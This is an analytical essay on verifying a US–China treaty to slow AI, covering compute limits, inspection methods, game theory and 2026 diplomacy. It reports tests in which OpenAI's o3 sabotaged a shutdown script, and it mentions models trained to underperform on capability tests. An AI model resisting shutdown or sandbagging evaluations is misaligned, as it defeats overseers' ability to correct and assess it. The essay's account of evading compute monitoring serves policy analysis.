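The limit on unmonitored chips would loosen in the same way. After three years of threefold annual gains, one H100 could do more than 16 could at the start. Ordinary home computers would eventually matter too, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

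The threefold figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared how well language models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, but their data were also consistent with anything from five to 14 months. The difference matters a great deal for a treaty:

| Compute needed halves every | Gain in one year | Gain in three years | Time until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 |
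|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 6 times | 7.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times | 4.4 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 147 times | 2.8 years |

The last column shows when developers could match the largest run permitted at the start without asking for approval. The range is wide partly because developers changed their data, model size and methods at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Progress was also uneven. According to Ho and colleagues, a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. The data end in 2023 and measure text prediction, so they provide little evidence about later methods for improving a model's reasoning.

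These figures come from a period when research was open and well funded. A ban on research would probably slow the gains, although developers could still adopt methods that others had already published. MIRI's draft would also let the head of the technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the United States and China would both have to approve the change. Either country could refuse if it was benefiting from the looser limit.

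### Six ways to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' work into two tasks. They have to check that declared uses of chips are what the owner says they are, and they have to make sure there are no undeclared ones. The paper, from the American research organisation RAND, covers projects that use thousands of chips for months. It describes six methods, which it calls layers because each could catch violations that the others miss:

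| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it runs | Some versions are common, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Some could fit existing chips; the strongest need new equipment |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much work the chips did | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
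| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Could start soon; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Already exists, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

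In the sensor method, the operator lists the jobs its chips have run, and inspectors repeat parts of those jobs on chips they trust. If the results match, the inspectors add up the compute in the listed jobs and compare it with the total estimated from power meter readings. A large gap would mean the operator had left something out.

The meters would have to be very accurate. Under the assumptions used above, 10,000 chips do about 10^25 operations in a month. If the meters' estimate could be wrong by 10%, the operator could hide 10^24 operations, an entire run at MIRI's limit, within the margin of error. Inspectors would need better meters or a second method to reduce that margin.

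Baker and colleagues think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that all six together would give states good reason for confidence. But they expect states could evade the three hardware layers until engineers solve many problems, such as determining from the traffic between chips that a data centre ran only the job its owner declared. For now, an agreement would depend mainly on spies and on people who disclose what they know.

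### A data centre that both sides trust

Harack and colleagues describe how the hardware could work without exposing the model, the data or military secrets. This would ease the trade-off between proving compliance and protecting secrets, which has stopped many other agreements. Their scheme uses a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from a file. The code reveals nothing useful about the file, but it no longer matches if anyone changes the file.

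Suppose a developer in China trains a model. As the work proceeds, approved equipment in its data centre produces commitments for the code, the training data and the weights, and sends only these commitments to the Americans. Later the developer takes the files themselves to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments, then run tests that the Americans wrote. Both sides learn the results without the Americans seeing the files or the developer seeing the tests.

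The equipment that produces the commitments could be part of the AI chips or a separate device on the network. Some leading chips already have suitable features, but each side would have to trust a chip too complex for anyone to inspect fully without destroying it. A separate device could be simpler, and the two sides could examine it or make it together. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install such devices in as little as several months of concentrated work, but acknowledge that nobody knows what the devices would cost on a large scale.

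They conclude that, when they wrote, states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. The estimate already assumes some difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and training spread over many small sites. It also assumes that governments pay for the work. Without that funding, the methods could be just as unready five years later.

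### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Some advocates of a slowdown think governments need not wait for new equipment. AI Frontiers' commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which Chinese inspectors would work inside American AI companies and American inspectors inside Chinese ones. They could read internal messages, code and records of computer jobs, question employees and walk through data centres, but could not change anything. AI systems would help them search the records.

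The inspections could start quickly because most companies already record much of this information for their own purposes. Inspectors could also enforce rules that can't be checked with a power meter. For example, they could see whether a company was letting AI systems design new ones on their own, and limit how long those systems worked without a person checking them.

The drawback is that each country would see almost everything its rival's companies were doing. The commentary responds that spies and departing employees already carry these secrets abroad, which is partly true, but a stolen document reveals less than permanent access to every document would. The commentary also compares the plan with American and Russian inspectors counting nuclear warheads. But those warheads were under covers, so the comparison suggests that states more readily accept inspections that reveal less.

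Inspectors in a company's offices would not see a second project elsewhere. To find one, AI Frontiers proposes comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips each country had declared, then checking the result against satellite images and electricity use. This would be easier because a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips. But if a country had bought a million chips, a 1% error in the records could leave 10,000 unaccounted for, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in a month. The total in the register would have to be much more accurate than the troop figures that NATO and the Warsaw Pact disputed in Vienna.

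### Capability added after the main training run

Critics of limits on training compute point out that a model can improve after its main training run. In post-training, developers train it further on examples or reward it for solving problems. They can also let it use more computing for each answer, so that it tries several approaches and checks its work. A limit on only the main run would not cover either method.

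MIRI's draft limits further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP per run. A run of that size would take about three days on 1,000 chips, so inspectors would have to watch continuously. The parties would still have to agree whether several runs on the same model counted together. Harack and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to fully govern small changes to a model once its weights are widespread, because such changes take so little compute. Researchers are trying to build models that resist further training, but this work is at an early stage, and such models would also be harder for honest users to repair.

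AI Frontiers proposes to judge post-training by its results. Inspectors would test a model before and after post-training, and could bar the company from deploying it if its general abilities had increased too much. They could still allow training that made the model safer or better at an approved task such as medical research. These tests would cover improvements that used little compute, but the two sides would have to agree on them, and a developer might train a model to do badly on them.

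The draft has no comparable limit on compute spent while using a model. In a year, 10,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations running existing models, more than 100 times the compute of the largest training run MIRI would permit. Scher and colleagues accepted this because in August 2025 they did not think existing models were clearly capable of speeding up AI research substantially. They warned that if models became able to do so, an agreement would need more intrusive controls on use. Their judgment already looks doubtful, since in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. In the version they published that month, Scher and colleagues kept the claim that the plan would work "if implemented today".

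States could limit the use of AI as well as its training. Harack and colleagues suggest that a data centre produce commitments for every request and answer. Inspectors would then choose a random sample to examine in the neutral facility. The operator could not know in advance which exchanges the inspectors would choose, and could not change those exchanges afterwards. As with visits to military sites, a sample would probably reveal a large violation, such as using thousands of chips for automated research, but could easily miss a single dangerous conversation.

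### AI inside weapons

Limits on large training runs might not affect weapons much. A model that lets a drone recognise a vehicle can be far smaller than a leading language model, so an army could train it without coming near the threshold. States that worry about weapons choosing and attacking targets on their own would need separate rules for those weapons.

Harack and colleagues think states' ability to verify such rules would be very limited today and still limited after five years of serious effort, although researchers have studied the problem for more than a decade. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, so armies have strong reasons to keep inspectors away. The weapons also move around, unlike data centres, and their owners can change the software after an inspection.

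One possible rule would require a person to approve each attack. An army could show inspectors that a weapon's onboard computer has no connection to the firing mechanism, and that the weapon fires only when it receives a signal from outside. But another computer, instead of a person, could send that signal. The rule would still restrict the weapon somewhat, because it would need a working radio or cable link, which would limit its range and give the enemy something to jam.

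Inspectors could instead check that the weapon's computer is too weak to run a model capable of fighting alone. This inspection would also reveal much about the weapon. The limit would become less useful as models became more efficient. A third option is to test a model in a secure facility and then prove that the weapon contains that model and no other. The necessary hardware probably does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues think engineers might be able to build it with several years of work. But some versions would prevent an army from updating its software, which few armies would accept during a war.

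An army might find it easier to keep records and reveal them later. Each weapon would log what it did, and the army would regularly give the other side cryptographic commitments to the logs. After the war, a neutral body could examine the logs and confirm that nobody had altered them. This would protect secrets while they mattered most, but it could not stop a violation in time. The other side would also have to trust that the weapons had recorded events accurately.

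According to Harack and colleagues, diplomats have shifted their focus from technical limits to whether a responsible human command controls the weapon. States mostly conduct their own reviews, and other countries see very little of them. A log could help show that an officer approved an attack, but it would be much harder to show that the officer had enough time and information to refuse.

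## Whether rival states would accept limits on AI

Better inspection can show a government that its rival is complying, but the government must first prefer a limit to a race. The United States leads China in AI, so by accepting a freeze it would give up its chance to turn that lead into a lasting advantage. China would lose its chance to catch up, but the freeze would also stop the gap from growing.

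### When both would accept a freeze

Suppose the two states can freeze AI at its present level or go on racing. On a scale of 0 to 100, a freeze is worth 60 to the United States and 40 to China. The winner of a race gets 90 and the loser gets 10, but there is a chance *d* that both lose control of their systems and get nothing. If nobody loses control, the United States wins with probability *p*. It prefers a freeze when

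60 ≥ (1 − d)(90p + 10(1 − p))

and China prefers one when

40 ≥ (1 − d)(10p + 90(1 − p))

| Chance that both lose control | United States accepts if its chance of winning is | China accepts if the American chance is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% or less | 62.5% or more |
| 10% | 71% or less | 57% or more |
| 20% | 81% or less | 50% or more |
| 40% | Any figure | 29% or more |

With no shared danger, the two sides' payoffs add up to 100 whether they freeze or race, so one side can gain only what the other loses. The United States refuses a freeze if its lead looks lasting, and China refuses if that lead looks short, because it would rather keep its chance of overtaking. If the shared danger is 20%, both accept a freeze as long as the American chance of winning the race is between 50% and 81%.

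Different terms can help outside that range. If the American chance of winning were 90% and the danger 20%, the United States would expect 66 from racing and would turn down a freeze worth 60 to it. China would expect only 14 from racing, so both would do better under a freeze worth 70 to the United States and 30 to China. China would then have to formally accept an inferior position, as Japan did in the naval treaty of 1922, and Japan's navy came to resent it.

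The governments may also disagree about who is likely to win. If the United States put its own chance at 80% and China put it at 40%, both would refuse limits if they saw no danger. At a 20% danger, only the United States would accept, and at 40% both would. Each government also has to see the danger for itself, because a leader who sees none has no reason to stop on account of a rival's fears.

Doubts about compliance narrow the range of odds at which a state would accept a freeze. Suppose the danger is 20% and the United States sees a one in four chance that China would secretly keep going and win. The United States would then accept a freeze only if its own chance of winning an open race were 61% or less. Without this doubt, the limit would be 81%.

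### How long the lead will last

The American government talks as if the winner of the race will keep the prize. President Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Seeking talks is how a follower should behave in the example, although an American official has an obvious interest in describing China that way.

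Estimates of America's lead over China in AI depend on what people measure. Chinese models trail American ones by months on general tests, but Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind". Officials who look at chips may therefore expect the lead to last longer than those who look at models.

A longer lead over China in AI gives the United States more to lose by signing a mutual freeze. It also gives the United States more room to slow down without China. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is discussing a slowdown that China does not join when he argues that democracies can slow their own development only by as much as they are ahead, and should therefore keep their lead "as large as possible".

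It is also unclear how far ahead the United States would need to be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who works at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks Americans keep finding new reasons to feel insecure. For example, they point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, although its AI companies lack enough advanced chips to use it. They also worry about Chinese researchers going home, but of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. If Qian is right, the United States could think its lead makes an agreement unnecessary and still feel too insecure to risk one.

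### The case against an agreement

Michaela Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, reject arms control for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they call it a category error because arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general capability like industrial strength. The same model can draft a contract, write fraudulent emails and help design a protein, and an inspector could not tell these uses apart by examining what its owner possesses. They conclude that chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity are all unsuitable for caps.

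They also expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with the Soviet record during the Cold War and with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other powers knew about but did not punish. They add that China is behind in models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain if a treaty slowed everyone else while China tried to speed up.

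Dodge and Hochberg cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 as evidence of how China behaves. A group backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool to do 80 to 90% of the work, attacking about 30 targets and getting into roughly four. Three months earlier, China's premier had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Dodge and Hochberg see that proposal as an attempt to write the rules and obtain technology. They recall the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of 1953, which spread nuclear knowledge for civilian use, some of which ended up in weapons programmes.

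They propose instead that the United States and its allies use their control of the chip supply to deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them, remote access to data centres and trained staff. They cite estimates that this control has a half-life of five to ten years, and think strict enforcement could make it ten. Meanwhile, they want American companies to develop AI as fast as possible.

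### Which premises are facts

Some of the inputs to AI can be counted. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, a great deal of power and a building to hold them, though a finished model can be put to a new use without any visible sign. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, calls a large training run a "reasonably visible industrial event" that leaves evidence before the model is complete. He concedes that training compute will not be a good measure forever.

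Dodge and Hochberg's own policy of denying chips to China depends on knowing where chips go. If officials can track chips well enough to enforce it, inspectors should be able to count at least some of them. But denial can tolerate more leaks than a freeze can. If a tenth of the chips get through, China is still behind, but a hidden tenth could be decisive if everyone else had stopped.

American chip controls reportedly have substantial leaks, though. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips. Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities trying to rent restricted chips through cloud services. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that within a year of the United States tightening its controls, a Chinese company was making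 chips for Huawei phones that the controls were meant to prevent. Phone chips are far from competitive AI chips, but the controls also gave China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry.

The historical record on cheating is more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge. The Soviet Union built an illegal radar but also destroyed its intermediate-range missiles while American inspectors watched. In their German example, other governments knew about the violations and did nothing, which supports agreeing on a response in advance as much as it supports having no treaty.

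The possibility of losing control of AI is harder for Dodge and Hochberg to answer. They themselves describe tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. These were contrived tests of a model that is now old, but Dodge and Hochberg take them as a sign that controlling advanced AI is very important. If so, a faster American programme endangers Americans too, and a shared danger made a freeze possible in the example. They could reply that a treaty only one side obeyed would leave the danger in place and put China in charge of it.

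| Premise | Kind | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can find and count chips and large training runs | Factual | Trials at working data centres |
| China would cheat | Partly factual | How well it could hide a run, and what it would lose if caught |
| Chip controls can preserve the lead for ten years | A forecast | Chinese chip production and the scale of smuggling |
| Developers could lose control of advanced AI | Factual but disputed | Tests of newer models in realistic conditions |
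| An American victory is worth the risks of racing | Political | Nothing that anyone can measure |
| A given chance of missing a violation is acceptable | Political | Nothing that anyone can measure |

Dodge and Hochberg treat most of these questions as settled by the nature of the Chinese government. But someone who shares their view of that government could still favour an agreement if inspectors could catch cheating early and racing were very dangerous, and someone who trusts China more could oppose one because the chips are too hard to find.

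### Spying, access and doubt

Daley thinks three familiar problems would make each other worse. Suppose China agreed to report only the total computing its data centres did each month, because daily figures might reveal when a military project began. American officials could not tell from the monthly total whether it included a forbidden training run. Senators who disliked the agreement would cite this and demand daily figures. That would confirm China's fear of espionage, and China might then restrict access further.

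AI can speed up this cycle by piecing together secrets from data that look harmless. A record of when chips were idle or broken, for example, may show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state also has to consider what future AI systems will be able to extract from data its rival has kept.

Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, would extend the information barrier to the whole agreement. The inspected state could also check what the equipment had collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unneeded information in six limited tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture whether this would work against a determined state. He also wants experts from both sides to test possible ways of cheating before politicians take positions, so that opponents cannot invent a new technical objection whenever an agreement is close. Similar work for the nuclear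 test ban took scientists two decades.

He proposes a first agreement more modest than a freeze. The United States and China would tell each other in advance about any training run above an agreed size, and could then carry it out under monitoring. Only undeclared runs above that size would be illegal. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed, and a joint office would compare them with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong.

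With mutual warning, the two governments would not have to agree on how much each may have. Missing a rival's secret run would also do less harm than under a freeze, because the state that missed it would still have its own programme going. But the monitoring would have to be nearly as good as for a cap, and it would have to detect the run while it was still under way. Daley writes that detection "provides information, not a warning" once a state has trained a model and copied it.

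He thinks such an agreement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last. A state in the lead that expected a permanent monopoly would gain little by announcing its plans. Announcements could also speed up the race if each one led the other side to start a larger training run.

### Talking without negotiating

Two other specialists, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), would start with even less. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, they propose regular meetings of technical experts, with no bargaining. Each side would explain how it tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to attack computer networks or make biological weapons, and how it reduces the danger. Neither would have to adopt a safeguard because the other had. Chip exports, Chinese access to American models and China's practice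 of publishing its models would stay off the agenda.

One possible model for limits on AI is the 2024 statement in which President Biden and Xi Jinping said humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government wanted that rule for itself, so neither needed to trust the other. The two countries' May 2024 meeting on AI in Geneva is a warning. The United States sent technical experts, China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

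Others hope for more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants talks that would put some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests agreed red lines on matters such as cyberattacks and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments do not yet trust each other enough. An exchange of methods is easy to start because it requires so little of either government, but for the same reason it would not restrain a government that saw an advantage in taking a risk.

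Amir thinks armies would keep some restraints without being forced to. An army whose machines escalate a conflict without permission is the first to suffer, so it should want human control over lethal force whatever its enemy does. This argument is persuasive for nuclear weapons, where a few minutes' delay may prevent a catastrophe, but less so for air defence or drone combat, where the faster side may win. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the American government's broadcaster, VOA, that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to decide and act before its enemies can. Liao supports human control but thinks it needs clear limits, because commanders under pressure may accept whatever a machine recommends.

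### What governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese diplomacy in 2026 mostly kept to modest steps. When Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on keeping powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups. China confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. In July, employees of AI companies sent a letter asking for tools to pace AI development, but it did not commit any government to anything.

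The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI after Xi's visit to Washington in September. Each government published its own wording, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two versions side by side. Both announce talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due by or in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", while the English text from China's State Council calls it AI. Neither government made clear what would count as an incident or what they would have to tell each other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

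The United States and China also wanted different things from their AI dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the dialogue important but wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

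Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A shorter report of his remarks by Shi and Liu (2026) for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, mentioned shared risks and the prevention of misunderstandings. Six days after the speech, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips.

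Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying that no major operation should begin without a person involved. The first rule is broader than the other two. A drone that picked its own target would break the first but might not break the others, because one strike is unlikely to count as a major operation.

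VOA reported that no written statement after the talks contained Trump and Xi's understanding that humans must stay in charge of military AI decisions. Trump spoke more loosely of "joint guardrails". News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that the leaders did put other things in writing at Shenzhen, including a declaration with Vladimir Putin that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The Pentagon had announced a new command for autonomous warfare at the end of September.

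In early December, with a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi a few days away, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said the United States wanted stability with China but insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also reports talks between the two militaries on avoiding accidents and unsafe encounters, but it mentions no new limits on AI.

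In a wider negotiation at the United Nations in Geneva, governments have since 2014 discussed weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. They had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a 2026 review conference, but they work by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said governments must ban the use and distribution of such weapons, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026). His proposal goes much further than the Shenzhen understanding, which would still allow autonomy in smaller actions under two of Bessent's three wordings.

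| Step in 2026 | Limit | Baseline | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | None; a request for tools | None | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | None | None | None |
| Testing methods described by Bessent, November | None | None | None |
| Shenzhen understanding, November | On military use, with key terms undefined | None | None announced |
| Guterres's appeal, November | A proposed ban on autonomous weapons | Not needed for a complete ban | Not specified |

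The only precise limits on AI hardware between the United States and China are those the United States imposed unilaterally. The most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200. These limits restrict only China's supplies, and China has promised nothing in return.

### States outside the bargain

An agreement between the United States and China would also depend on states outside it. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Other countries host data centres whose owners rent out chips to foreigners. Daley's scheme has only two parties, but he acknowledges that a real one would need the cooperation of states with chips, cloud services or parts of a training run on their territory.

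To keep chips from China under its November restrictions, the United States had to scrutinize exports to several other countries more closely and stop Chinese companies from using servers remotely, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A freeze would present the same difficulty, since inspectors would have to follow American customers abroad, and China would want to see the results.

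A refuge could be small. By the earlier arithmetic, 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. A small state with cheap power could host that many, and would earn more from them if the great powers had closed their own large sites. It could also improve published models, which include almost all of the Chinese ones, instead of training a new one from scratch.

Together, the United States and China could do much about this, because a new refuge would need chips from a supply chain that one or the other can influence. But the states in that chain would lose sales and might ask for compensation or a say in the rules. They would also need to know which body they were joining. China prefers the United Nations and has proposed its own world organisation, while other governments have discussed an American-led coalition. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep both ideas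 separate from the bilateral talks. That would make the talks easier to hold but leave the other states out of them.

Amir sees a role for countries such as Australia, which cannot build the most advanced AI systems but can draft rules that each rival would reject if the other proposed them. Neutral wording might help with agreements on crisis channels or human control of weapons. It would help less with a cap on training, because a host state would have to open its data centres to inspectors and turn away paying customers.
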